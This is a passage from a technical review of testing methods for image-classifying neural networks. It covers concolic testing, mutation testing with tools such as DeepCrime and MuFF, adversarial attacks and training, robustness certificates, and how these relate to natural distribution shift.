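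For one MNIST image, the highest ratio of output change to input change among a million random pairs was 3.23, and most pairs were below 2. DeepConcolic found ratios of up to 10.38. A tester who relied on random pairs would therefore have thought the network about three times as stable around that image as it was. DeepConcolic also did much better than random pairs across 50 images from each dataset.

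Random sampling is a weak baseline, however, because any reasonable search for high ratios should beat it. Also, 10.38 is only a lower limit on the constant, and an upper limit would require a robustness proof. The method is barely symbolic, since the search runs the network on actual inputs and solves no equations for its neurons. Sun and colleagues call optimisation symbolic because, like a constraint solver, it handles a whole set of inputs in one run.

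### Concolic testing of transformers

DeepConcolic's linear program relies on ReLU being piecewise linear, but transformers, the design behind current language models, also use functions that are not. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents a concolic tester for small transformers that classify images.

Their tester is designed to change the model's label, not to raise coverage. They rewrote the model in plain Python so that the tool PyCT could follow each calculation. PyCT treats one or more pixels as unknowns. For every number that depends on them, it keeps both the value in the current run and a formula in terms of the unknowns. When the program reaches a comparison, PyCT records the branch not taken and the conditions for taking it. A solver then looks for pixel values that meet those conditions.

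A model can have thousands of such branches, and solving each one takes time. Hong and colleagues order them by influence, using SHAP values, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output relative to a background sample of training inputs. A branch's influence is the average size of the SHAP values of the neurons linked to it. The solver tries the most influential branch first and moves on to the next if it finds no solution. When it finds one, the tester runs the model on the new input and stops if the label has changed. Otherwise, the tester adds the branches from that run to the list.

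Attention is the hardest part of a transformer for the solver. An attention layer gives each part of the input a score against every other part, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax finds the largest score in the row, subtracts it from all the scores, and applies the exponential function. Finding the largest score involves comparisons, which PyCT can treat as branches. But PyCT cannot put exponentials into its formulas, so it replaces them with their numerical values from the current run.

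Hong and colleagues work through a tiny model whose input is the numbers 2 and 1, with the first treated as an unknown, *v*. The first row of attention scores is

$$\frac{3(v+1)^2}{\sqrt 2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{6(v+1)}{\sqrt 2}$$

At *v* = 2 the first score is larger, and softmax gives it a weight of 0.998. The second score is larger when *v* is between −1 and 1, so a solver exploring that branch might return *v* = 0.5. The correct weight for the first score at that value is about 0.17, but the formulas from the first run still contain 0.998. Errors like this can make the solver miss inputs that would change the label, but they cannot produce false reports because the tester runs the complete model on every candidate.

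In the 2026 revision, the concolic tester could change one pixel in each of 500 model-image pairs. It changed the predicted label in 60% of them, compared with 15% for differential evolution, a black-box search that uses only the model's outputs. Differential evolution keeps a pool of candidate changes and repeatedly combines them. Part of the concolic tester's advantage may come from its access to the model's internals. The solver also contributed, since random values in the same pixel changed the label only 1% to 5% of the time.

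Ordering the branches by influence mainly saved time. Compared with solving them in order of discovery, it raised the success rate from 56% to 60% and cut the median time by 51%. The benefit was less consistent in the 2025 version. On a one-layer transformer, influence ordering succeeded on 67 of 100 images, compared with 65 for order of discovery, and required solving about half as many sets of conditions per success. On a two-layer transformer, one form of influence ordering succeeded on 7 of 29 images, compared with 11 for order of discovery.

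The 2025 version also compared Hong and colleagues' tester with DeepConcolic on a very small digit classifier. DeepConcolic changed the label for 94 of 100 images when it measured distance by the number of changed pixels, but it altered the images heavily. When it measured distance by the largest pixel change, it succeeded on only one. Hong and colleagues' tester changed at most eight pixels and succeeded on 39 of 99 images with influence ordering and 15 without it. The limits on image changes differ too much for these results to show which tool is better. The results fit the tools' aims, since DeepConcolic looks for inputs that activate neurons and checks the label only afterwards.

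A changed label is not always an error, because the model may have misclassified the original image and classified the altered one correctly. Hong and colleagues also do not claim that the altered images are realistic.

### Solver cost and natural shift

Concolic testing has mostly been limited to small networks because solving the linear programs takes a long time. On three networks that classify digits, with between 182 and 378 hidden neurons, Sun and colleagues measured 0.49 to 0.94 seconds per program, and deeper layers tended to take longer. At 0.75 seconds each, solving one program for every pair of neurons across two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons would take almost nine days, even if the larger network did not slow the solver down. They got similar results with far fewer targets by considering only the ten strongest connections into each neuron. For CIFAR-10 and a large ImageNet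 classifier, they used a gradient search instead, which may miss a suitable pair of inputs even where one exists.

Other solving methods have the same difficulty. DeepConcolic's alternative to linear programming was too slow to test sign-sign coverage with a limit on the number of changed pixels, which explains the gaps in the table. The two transformers in the 2025 study had only 8,747 and 103,795 parameters, yet the conditions from their last layers often took up more than a gigabyte. Guo and colleagues also criticise the targets, because a list of active neurons describes a network's behaviour only superficially.

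A faster solver would not make concolic tests look more like ordinary images. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) ran DeepConcolic for up to 12 hours from one seed on each of eight networks that classify handwritten digits or house numbers. They then checked the new inputs with two generative models of the training images, and both models classed every input as invalid. This suggests that DeepConcolic's distance check had not kept the tests close to ordinary images. People may still be able to recognise the digits, because an image can be unlike the training data and still be readable.

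The distance check also excludes most of the changes that occur in real use. Dimming a photograph by 40% changes a white pixel from 1 to 0.6, and this difference of 0.4 exceeds a limit of 0.3. Moving a white digit one pixel sideways on a black background can change some pixels from 0 to 1, the largest change possible. Both images remain easy to recognize. A limit of 100 changed pixels would also exclude the dimmed photograph, because dimming changes every pixel that isn't black. Raising the brightness limit to 0.5 would allow the dimmed photograph, but it would also allow a plain mid-grey rectangle, because no pixel in any image differs from mid-grey by more than 0.5.

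This restriction comes from the distance rule, not from linear programming. Changing the brightness multiplies every pixel by the same factor, α, so within one activation pattern the sums remain linear in α. For the seed (0.2, 0.6) in the small network, $u_2$ becomes 0.8α − 1, which reaches zero when α is 1.25, so brightening the input by 25% switches on the second neuron. The first neuron's sum becomes −0.4α, so no change in brightness will switch it on. A tester could search for such natural changes, but would still have to decide how bright or dark a picture can get before people stop recognising it.

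## Mutation testing of neural networks

A test suite can activate every neuron in a network without revealing any of the network's faults. Mutation testing checks more directly whether a suite would reveal a fault. The tester makes copies of a program, called mutants, each with a deliberate fault, and counts how many the tests detect. For neural networks, the tester alters the model, unlike in fuzzing, where "mutate" means altering the inputs.

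### Mutants of a one-line program

Suppose an online shop gives free delivery on orders of more than $50 and charges only whole dollars. The rule is one line of code, `free = total > 50`, and the shop tests it with totals of 20 and 80. The table shows how three mutants behave on these tests and on a third total, 50.

| Version | 20 | 80 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: `total > 50` | not free | free | not free |
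| Mutant 1: `total < 50` | free | not free | not free |
| Mutant 2: `total >= 50` | not free | free | free |
| Mutant 3: `total >= 51` | not free | free | not free |

A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's. Both of the shop's tests kill mutant 1. Mutant 2 survives them, which shows that neither test checks the rule at exactly $50. Adding a test at $50 kills it. No test can kill mutant 3 because it is equivalent to the original, meaning it gives the same answer for every whole number.

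The mutation score is the share of mutants that the test suite kills, ideally excluding equivalent mutants. In this example, the score is 1/2 with two tests and 2/2 with three. The method assumes that tests that detect small artificial faults will also detect real ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites several studies that support this assumption for ordinary software, including one of bugs at Google.

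### DeepMutation

A tester can make a faulty neural network, or mutant, by changing the training data or training program and then training a new network, or by changing the weights or neurons of a network that is already trained. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed eight rules, called mutation operators, for each approach. The operators applied before training include mislabelling or deleting some of the data and removing a layer. Those applied after training include adding noise to weights, blocking a neuron's output and swapping two neurons.

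Post-training mutants take much less computation to create because they need no training, but they do not resemble ordinary mistakes. A developer may accidentally mislabel photographs but is unlikely to swap two neurons. Ma and colleagues did not intend any of their operators to simulate human errors directly.

DeepMutation also changes the mutation score to count the classes killed in each mutant. Among thousands of test images, at least one will probably expose almost any mutant, so nearly every large suite would score close to 100% if the score only counted exposed mutants. A test image kills a class of a mutant if the original network correctly puts the image in that class and the mutant does not. The score is the total number of classes killed across all mutants, divided by the number of mutants times the number of classes. For two mutants of a ten-class digit classifier, a suite that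 kills classes 3 and 8 of one and only class 8 of the other scores 3/20, or 15%.

Ma and colleagues tried this on two digit classifiers and a CIFAR-10 network. They compared samples drawn evenly from all classes with samples in which one class supplied about 80% of the images. The even samples always scored higher. This is reassuring but not surprising, because the score counts the classes in which a fault is exposed. In a skewed sample of 1,000 images, each of the other nine classes has only about 22 images that could expose a fault, compared with 100 in an even sample.

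Images near the decision boundary are the most likely to kill mutants, because a small change to the network can change its output for them. A test suite can therefore get a high mutation score by including many such images.

### A statistical rule for killing mutants

DeepMutation compares one original network with one copy of each mutant. But retraining a network with a different random seed can change which images it gets wrong, so the tests may "kill" a retrained copy that has no fault.

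Post-training operators are also random, since the weights or neurons they change are chosen at random. In *MUFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) used an operator that reverses the activation of randomly chosen neurons to make two mutants of the same digit classifier. The mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points.

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, use a statistical rule that two of them had helped to develop. They train the original program 20 times and the mutated program 20 times, then measure the accuracy of all 40 networks on the test suite. The suite kills the mutant if the difference between the two groups meets two conditions:

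- it is statistically significant (p < 0.05);
- its effect size, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, is at least 0.5.

Suppose the original networks average 99.0% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points within each group. A mutant that averages 98.9% has an effect size of 1 and a p-value of about 0.003, so the suite kills it, while a mutant that averages 98.97% has an effect size of 0.3 and survives.

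A mutant close to the threshold may still survive one set of 20 trainings but not another. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) warn in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* that statistical rules can give such inconsistent results, and propose a Bayesian method that makes the decision more consistent.

### DeepCrime's score

Humbatova and colleagues took their operators from three studies of real faults in deep learning programs, which drew on developers' questions, bug reports and interviews. They derived 35 operators and built 24 into their tool, DeepCrime. The operators all act before training and include mislabelling training data, adding noise to it, training for too short a time, and choosing an unsuitable loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce).

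Many operators have a setting, such as the percentage of training data to alter. DeepCrime searches for the mildest setting at which a set of inputs kills the mutant, by repeatedly halving the range. It does this for the training data as well as the test suite, because a network should be most sensitive to the data it learned from. The score for one operator is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{settings killed by both the test suite and the training data}}{\text{settings killed by the training data}}$$

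Kim and colleagues give an example in which the operator adds noise to part of the training data. The training data kill every mutant with noise in 30% or more of the data, while the test suite kills mutants only from 50%. The score is

$$\frac{1.0 - 0.5}{1.0 - 0.3} = \frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.71$$

The suite therefore misses the faults between 30% and 50%. The overall score is the average over all operators. A score of 1 means the suite is as sensitive to these faults as the training data.

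The formula leaves out any mutant that the training data cannot kill, on the assumption that it is probably equivalent to the original. This assumption is questionable when the concern is performance on new data. For example, dropout switches off random neurons during training to help a network do well on inputs it has not seen, so a bad dropout setting might lower accuracy only on such inputs. In DeepCrime's evaluation, the training data never killed a mutant with a changed dropout setting, so these mutants could not count towards any suite's score.

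The evaluation covered five systems and took 13,400 training runs. On four of the systems, Humbatova and colleagues compared the full test set with a weaker one. For the two classifiers, they made the weaker set by keeping only inputs on which the network was completely confident, which left 4,813 of 10,000 digits. For the two systems that predict angles, they removed inputs with small or stable errors. They repeated the comparison with DeepMutation++, a later version of DeepMutation that makes only post-training mutants.

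| System | DeepMutation++, weak and full set | DeepCrime, weak and full set |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.12, 1.00 |
| Speaker recognition | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.47, 0.85 |
| Steering angle | 0.19, 0.20 | 0.00, 0.77 |
| Direction of gaze | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.62, 0.93 |

DeepCrime's score dropped much further than DeepMutation++'s when the test set became weaker. The two tools calculate their scores differently, which could explain part of the gap, but Kim and colleagues later applied DeepCrime's rule to both. Moving to the weak set then lowered the score by an average of 52% for DeepCrime and 17% for DeepMutation++. However, for the classifiers, the weak sets lacked the borderline inputs that are most likely to kill mutants. The experiment shows that DeepCrime can detect when such inputs are missing, but not that it can detect when a whole kind of input is missing, such as photographs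 taken at dusk.

### Comparing mutants with real faults

Mutation operators based on real faults do not necessarily produce mutants that behave like those faults. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether they do, using 86 real faults with both a faulty and a corrected version available. Of these faults, 19 were in the training data and 67 in the training program. They made mutants from each corrected version with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++. They trained each corrected and faulty version five times and used five copies of each DeepCrime mutant.

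For every test input they calculated a killing probability, the share of pairs in which the original network is right and the mutant is wrong. They calculated the same figure for the faulty version. Writing these as $k_m(t)$ for the mutant and $k_f(t)$ for the real fault on input *t*, they defined two measures:

$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min(k_m(t), k_f(t))}{\sum_t k_m(t)} \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(k_m(t), k_f(t))}{\sum_t \max(k_m(t), k_f(t))}$$

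Coupling is high if the inputs that reveal the mutant also reveal the real fault. Overlap is high only if the reverse is true as well. Suppose three test inputs have killing probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for the mutant and 0.8, 0 and 0.6 for the fault. The smaller of the two values for each input add up to 0.4. Coupling divides this by the mutant's total of 0.6, which gives 0.67. Overlap divides it by the sum of the larger values, 1.6, which gives 0.25. Overlap is lower because the mutant matches only 0.4 of the fault's total of 1.4.

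DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64, with ties counted in DeepCrime's favour. Both advantages were statistically significant, but the absolute figures were modest. Median coupling was above 0.5 for most of DeepCrime's operators and reached about 0.6 for the best. Median overlap was between about 0.15 and 0.25, so a typical mutant and the real fault it represented mostly showed up on different inputs.

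Even high coupling can be misleading, because a fault that makes a network fail on almost every input will have high coupling with any mutant, however different their causes. Both measures were lower for faults in the training data than for faults in the program, and no operator reproduced the data faults closely. The study covered only classifiers with at most 29 layers, and only faults that the researchers could reproduce.

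### Fewer mutants and cheaper ones

Training 20 networks for every mutant is slow. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, DeepCrime needed an average of 5.7 hours per mutant, while DeepMutation++ needed 23 seconds. One way to save time is to make only the most useful mutants.

Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, rate DeepCrime's mutants on realism, which is the overlap measure above, and on resistance, which is how hard they are to kill:

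$$\text{resistance} = (1 - S)(1 - C)$$

*S* is the mutant's average killing probability over all test inputs. *C* is the average share of all mutants killed by the inputs that kill this one, with more weight on the inputs that kill it more reliably. If *S* is 0.1 and *C* is 0.3, resistance is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A mutant has high resistance if few inputs kill it and those inputs kill few other mutants.

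They grouped similar operator settings into 123 families and used 62 of the real faults to choose among them. They kept the 51 families in which at least a quarter of the mutants were at or above the median on both ratings. On the other 24 faults, using only these families cut the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194. The share of mutants that rated highly on both ratings rose from 22.1% to 26.6%, and the median ratings hardly changed.

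Deleting 55.6% of the mutants at random would have saved about as much time and left the medians roughly unchanged, so the benefit of choosing carefully is the rise of 4.5 percentage points. That rise shows that the choice generalizes only weakly to new faults.

Kim and colleagues built MuFF to make post-training mutants more useful. They suspected that existing operators change a network so much that any test suite, good or bad, kills the mutant. MuFF's operators only shrink weights, multiplying each chosen weight by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.3, for example, a weight of 2 becomes 1.4. One operator picks weights throughout the network, and the other picks neurons and shrinks their outgoing weights. MuFF then searches for a small λ at which the training data still kill the mutant.

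To deal with random variation, MuFF applies each operator to 20 separately trained originals and calculates the relative standard error of the mutants' performance:

$$\text{RSE} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{N}}$$

Here μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation and *N* is the number of copies. MuFF accepts the mutant if the error is below 5%, and otherwise makes 20 more copies, up to 100. With an average accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of 25 points, the error is 7.0% for 20 copies and 4.9% for 40, so 40 are enough.

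MuFF was about 61 times faster than DeepCrime, taking under six minutes per mutant. Replacing the full test set with the weak test set lowered MuFF's score by 77% on average, compared with 52% for DeepCrime. (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski describe MuFF as slightly less sensitive than DeepCrime, which does not match these published averages.) Some of MuFF's advantage in sensitivity may come from the scoring, because Kim and colleagues counted the drop as 100% whenever the weak set produced no usable mutants. MuFF's mutants do not imitate known mistakes, and the comparison with real faults did not include them.

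Lyons and Ghanbari (2025), in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, tested two ways to speed up mutation testing with post-training mutants on eight small networks. Changing groups of similar neurons together, instead of one at a time, cut testing time by 70% but raised the mutation score by 27% on average. Grouping similar mutants and testing one from each group cut it by 35%, with an average error of 2% in the mutation score. This average understates the size of the errors because scores that were too high cancelled out scores that were too low. Individual errors were larger when the groups were large.

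*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) proposes replacing the mutation score with the measure named in its title, which requires no mutants, and reports a positive correlation between the two. The same measure guided some of the fuzzing experiments described earlier. As a substitute, it can at best be as informative as the mutation score.

### Mutation scores and shifted inputs

A high mutation score shows that a test suite is sensitive to certain faults in the model. For example, accuracy on the suite would fall noticeably if a developer mislabelled much of the training data. The score does not show that the model is accurate, because it measures only how results on the suite change when testers introduce faults into the model.

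A high mutation score also does not show that the test suite resembles the data the model will receive in use. In DeepCrime's evaluation, the standard set of handwritten test digits scored 1.00, the highest possible, although those digits come from the same source as the training digits. Adding digits photographed in poor light could not have raised the score, even if the model had misclassified many of them.

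Mutation testing might expose some gaps in a test suite. Suppose the training data for a street-scene classifier include dusk photographs but the test suite has none. A mutant trained without those photographs would do worse on the original training data but might do just as well on the suite, and its survival would suggest which kind of input the suite lacks. If the training data contain no dusk photographs either, no mutant can be made by removing them, and the network's errors at dusk cannot affect the score. Errors on images from a hospital or camera that supplied no training data cannot affect it either.

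To test whether mutation scores are related to performance under distribution shift, researchers would need labelled data from a new source. They could build many test suites for the same set of networks, calculate each suite's mutation score, and check whether suites with higher scores were better at identifying the networks that fail on the new data. They would also have to compare suites of equal size and similar difficulty, since borderline inputs raise the score by themselves.

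None of the studies cited here has done this. Ma and colleagues compared different samples of the same data, and Humbatova and colleagues removed inputs from existing test sets. The closest result is a finding, cited in *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022), that adversarial examples are more sensitive than ordinary inputs to changes in the model, as expected for images close to the decision boundary. But an attacker or tester alters adversarial examples to cause an error, whereas the changes in an image from a new camera or a darker street are not chosen for that purpose.

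## Adversarial testing and its relation to natural shift

Held-out accuracy measures how well a model does on average, while adversarial testing measures the worst it does near each test input. The tester starts with a correctly labelled input and searches for a small change that makes the model err. This search is called an attack, and an altered input that causes an error is called an adversarial example. DeepConcolic searches with a solver, but most attacks follow the gradient, which is much faster.

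The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the test allows. Adversarial accuracy, also called robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every allowed change:

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i]$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's label for input *x*, δ is the change to the input, and the bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. A network that correctly labels all but one of a billion allowed versions of a photograph still scores zero for that photograph.

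Testers usually measure a change to an image by the largest difference in any pixel value or by straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 for the largest difference, about 3% of the brightness range, which people rarely notice. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports one standard network with 94.78% held-out accuracy and 0% adversarial accuracy.

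### Many tiny changes

The fast gradient sign method changes the image in a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

*L* is the loss, and the sign of its gradient shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. Each value therefore changes by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

Take a linear classifier with three inputs that answers "cat" when its score is positive:

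$$s = 0.5x_1 - 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3 - 0.3$$

For a cat with inputs (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), the score is 0.04, so the answer is right. To lower the score, the attack reduces the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. With a budget of 0.05 per input, the inputs become (0.55, 0.25, 0.45) and the score becomes −0.01, so the answer is wrong. The score fell by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.05 × 1.0. For a linear classifier, no other change within the budget can lower the score further. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses this fact in its analysis.

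A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, one for each of three colours in 1,024 pixels. Suppose a linear classifier gives each value a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an image scores 0.5. Changing one value by 8/255 moves the score by 0.0003, but changing every value by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 0.96. Changes about half that size are enough to change the label.

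Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Their combined effect on the score has a standard deviation of about 0.017, so the image is almost 29 standard deviations from an error. A tester would never find this error by trying random changes, but could find it in one step by using the gradient. The gap between worst-case and random changes grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is small for three inputs and large for an image.

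In a network, neurons switch on or off as the image changes, so the gradient calculated at the seed may no longer point the right way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big[x^{(t)} + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y))\big]$$

The step size is η. Π is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from the seed back to within that limit and keeps all values in the valid brightness range. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses typical settings of ε = 8/255, η = 2/255 and 100 steps. Four steps in the same direction reach the ε limit, and the remaining steps allow the search to change direction.

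### Weak attacks and standard suites

When an attack finds no error, the model may be robust, or the attack may have missed an error that exists. Measured adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's true adversarial accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues note.

Some defences make the search fail without removing the errors, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a developer might round every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change in a pixel usually does not change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. A slightly larger change may still push enough pixels over a rounding threshold to change the predicted label.

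In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed gradient masking and badly chosen attack settings for many inflated results. They built AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that need no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, adversarial accuracy was lower than reported, often by more than 10%.

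Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so it can work when the gradient is useless. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another on images 3 to 6, adversarial accuracy is 60% under either attack alone but at most 40% under all four. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB because it was much less effective than the other attacks on the models tested.

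Because AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four attacks, developers may design defences that happen to stop those four but not others. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack and also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. The leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained next to the AutoAttack score.

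The measured benefit of a defence can depend on the attack used to test it. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, appeared to raise the leading CIFAR-10 network's adversarial accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. According to RobustBench, accuracy was only 73.10% under a version of PGD that approximates the gradients of operations that are hard to differentiate, so the modified network was slightly worse than the original. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of two points also became a small loss.

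The table gives the best results on three of the leaderboard's tests, after those corrections. The ImageNet row comes from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Held-out accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

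The ImageNet figure is an AutoAttack score for a MeanSparse model, so it may also be too high. In July 2026, Bunzel found that the leaderboard had no models newer than 2024. These are the best public figures on the standard test, but more robust models may exist that nobody has submitted.

### Adversarial training

The leading models all owe their robustness to adversarial training. At each training step, the program attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. It looks for the weights θ that solve

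$$\min_\theta\;\text{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where E is the average over the training data. The method is expensive, because every update requires an attack. The CIFAR-10 leader also trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

Adversarial training usually lowers held-out accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Where accuracy was known for an ordinary model of exactly the same design, the average gap ranged from 4.0 points for one CIFAR-10 perturbation budget to 14.0 points for CIFAR-100. The adversarial and ordinary models were trained with different recipes, which may account for some of the gap.

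Adversarial training with a larger perturbation budget lowers accuracy on unaltered images more. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and reported 76.15% accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training with budgets of 0.5, 1 and 3, measured as straight-line distance, gave 73.2%, 70.4% and 62.8%. A developer who expects dim photographs and no attackers would want evidence that adversarial training helps with such photographs before accepting this loss.

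### What a certificate covers

Attacks can show that a model is not robust, but establishing that it is robust requires a proof. A robustness certificate proves that the model gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of one seed input.

The three-input classifier above has a score of 0.04 and absolute weights that add up to 1.0, which proves that no change smaller than 0.04 per input can make the score negative. For a ReLU network, a verifier can calculate the range of values each neuron could take. The section on concolic testing used two neurons with sums $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. If each input stays within 0.05 of the seed (0.2, 0.6), the first sum stays between −0.5 and −0.3 and the second between −0.3 and −0.1. Both neurons output zero for all these inputs, so the later layers receive the same values and the label cannot change. This proof covers infinitely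 many inputs, while testing can check only finitely many.

When larger changes to the input are allowed, some neurons could be either on or off, and the verifier must either check each combination or use looser ranges that may prove nothing. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that verification methods can handle either a limited number of neurons or changes to a limited number of inputs.

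A faster verifier would still prove nothing about most drifted inputs, because natural changes soon take an image outside the certified region, just as they take it outside DeepConcolic's distance limit. At a budget of 8/255, for example, a photograph with white areas can be dimmed by only about 3% before the proof no longer covers it.

Developers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that similar images get the same answer. Like held-out accuracy, it is an average over the test distribution and can fall in deployment. A developer could run the verifier on each new image, but without a label, the proof would not show whether that answer is correct.

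Bensalem and colleagues define a network's failure rate as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. They take each input's probability from the operational profile, an estimate of how often each input will occur in use. A certificate covers only inputs near one seed, which may make up a tiny part of that total. They conclude that existing methods cannot give safety-critical systems a provable guarantee, and propose statistical guarantees based on the operational profile instead.

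### The argument from random noise

Adversarial examples may still reveal something about ordinary shift. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that we should expect adversarial examples in networks that sometimes fail on randomly corrupted images.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier. Its errors lie beyond a flat boundary at some distance *d* from the seed. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to each of the image's *n* values. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can cause an error, and this part also has standard deviation σ, however large *n* is. If μ is the error rate in noise, then

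$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma) \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(*z*) is again the share of the standard bell curve below *z*. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

The noise as a whole has a typical length of σ√*n*, or 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, so a typical noisy image is more than 20 times as far from the seed as the nearest error is. If an image had only three values, the typical length would be about 0.17, and the nearest error would be further from the seed than a typical noisy image.

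The formula also shows how hard it is to remove nearby errors. One of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 tests allows changes to an image of up to 0.5 in straight-line distance. For a linear classifier to have no errors within that distance, its error rate under the same noise would have to be below about 3 in 10 million.

Ford and colleagues tested whether the relation between errors in noise and distance to the nearest error in a linear model also holds approximately for neural networks, which are not linear. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to find the nearest error, which is an adversarial example. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, this error was about as far away as the linear relation predicts.

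They also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for any classifier. If the error rate μ in Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a misclassified image. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23. The theorem applies to noisy images, so the argument for clean photographs depends on the measurements. One adversarially trained digit classifier did not fit the argument, because it resisted small deliberate changes but did no better in noise.

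If the two kinds of error are related, training against one should help with the other, and to some extent it did. Adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images, and training on noisy images made networks somewhat harder to attack. But both methods made networks less accurate on foggy and low-contrast images. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. The table shows how noise training affected an ImageNet network.

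| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Low contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Even the gain on noise was fragile. The noise-trained network's accuracy on images with the most severe noise fell from 57% to 10% after JPEG compression, although people can hardly see the difference.

Because robustness to attacks and robustness to noise are linked, developers can easily check a defence by testing it in noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences, including rounding and JPEG compression, that other researchers had already defeated. None improved accuracy in noise. A defence that appears to stop attacks but does not help with noise has probably only masked the gradient.

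Salvatore and colleagues offer a different geometric explanation. They started from random static and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned at least 90% confidence to a given class. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while real images of a class varied in about 10 to 20. If the region a network classifies as "cat" fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, lower-dimensional regions were correlated with higher adversarial accuracy, though this does not establish causation. Most of the region consists of static that no camera would produce, so the explanation offers little help in predicting errors on new photographs.

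### New photographs

Noise, fog filters and adversarial changes are synthetic shifts, made by altering existing images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural shifts, where the images are unaltered but come from a new source. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including many with adversarial training or special training images.

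More accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, so the team measured effective robustness, the accuracy a model has beyond what its held-out accuracy predicts:

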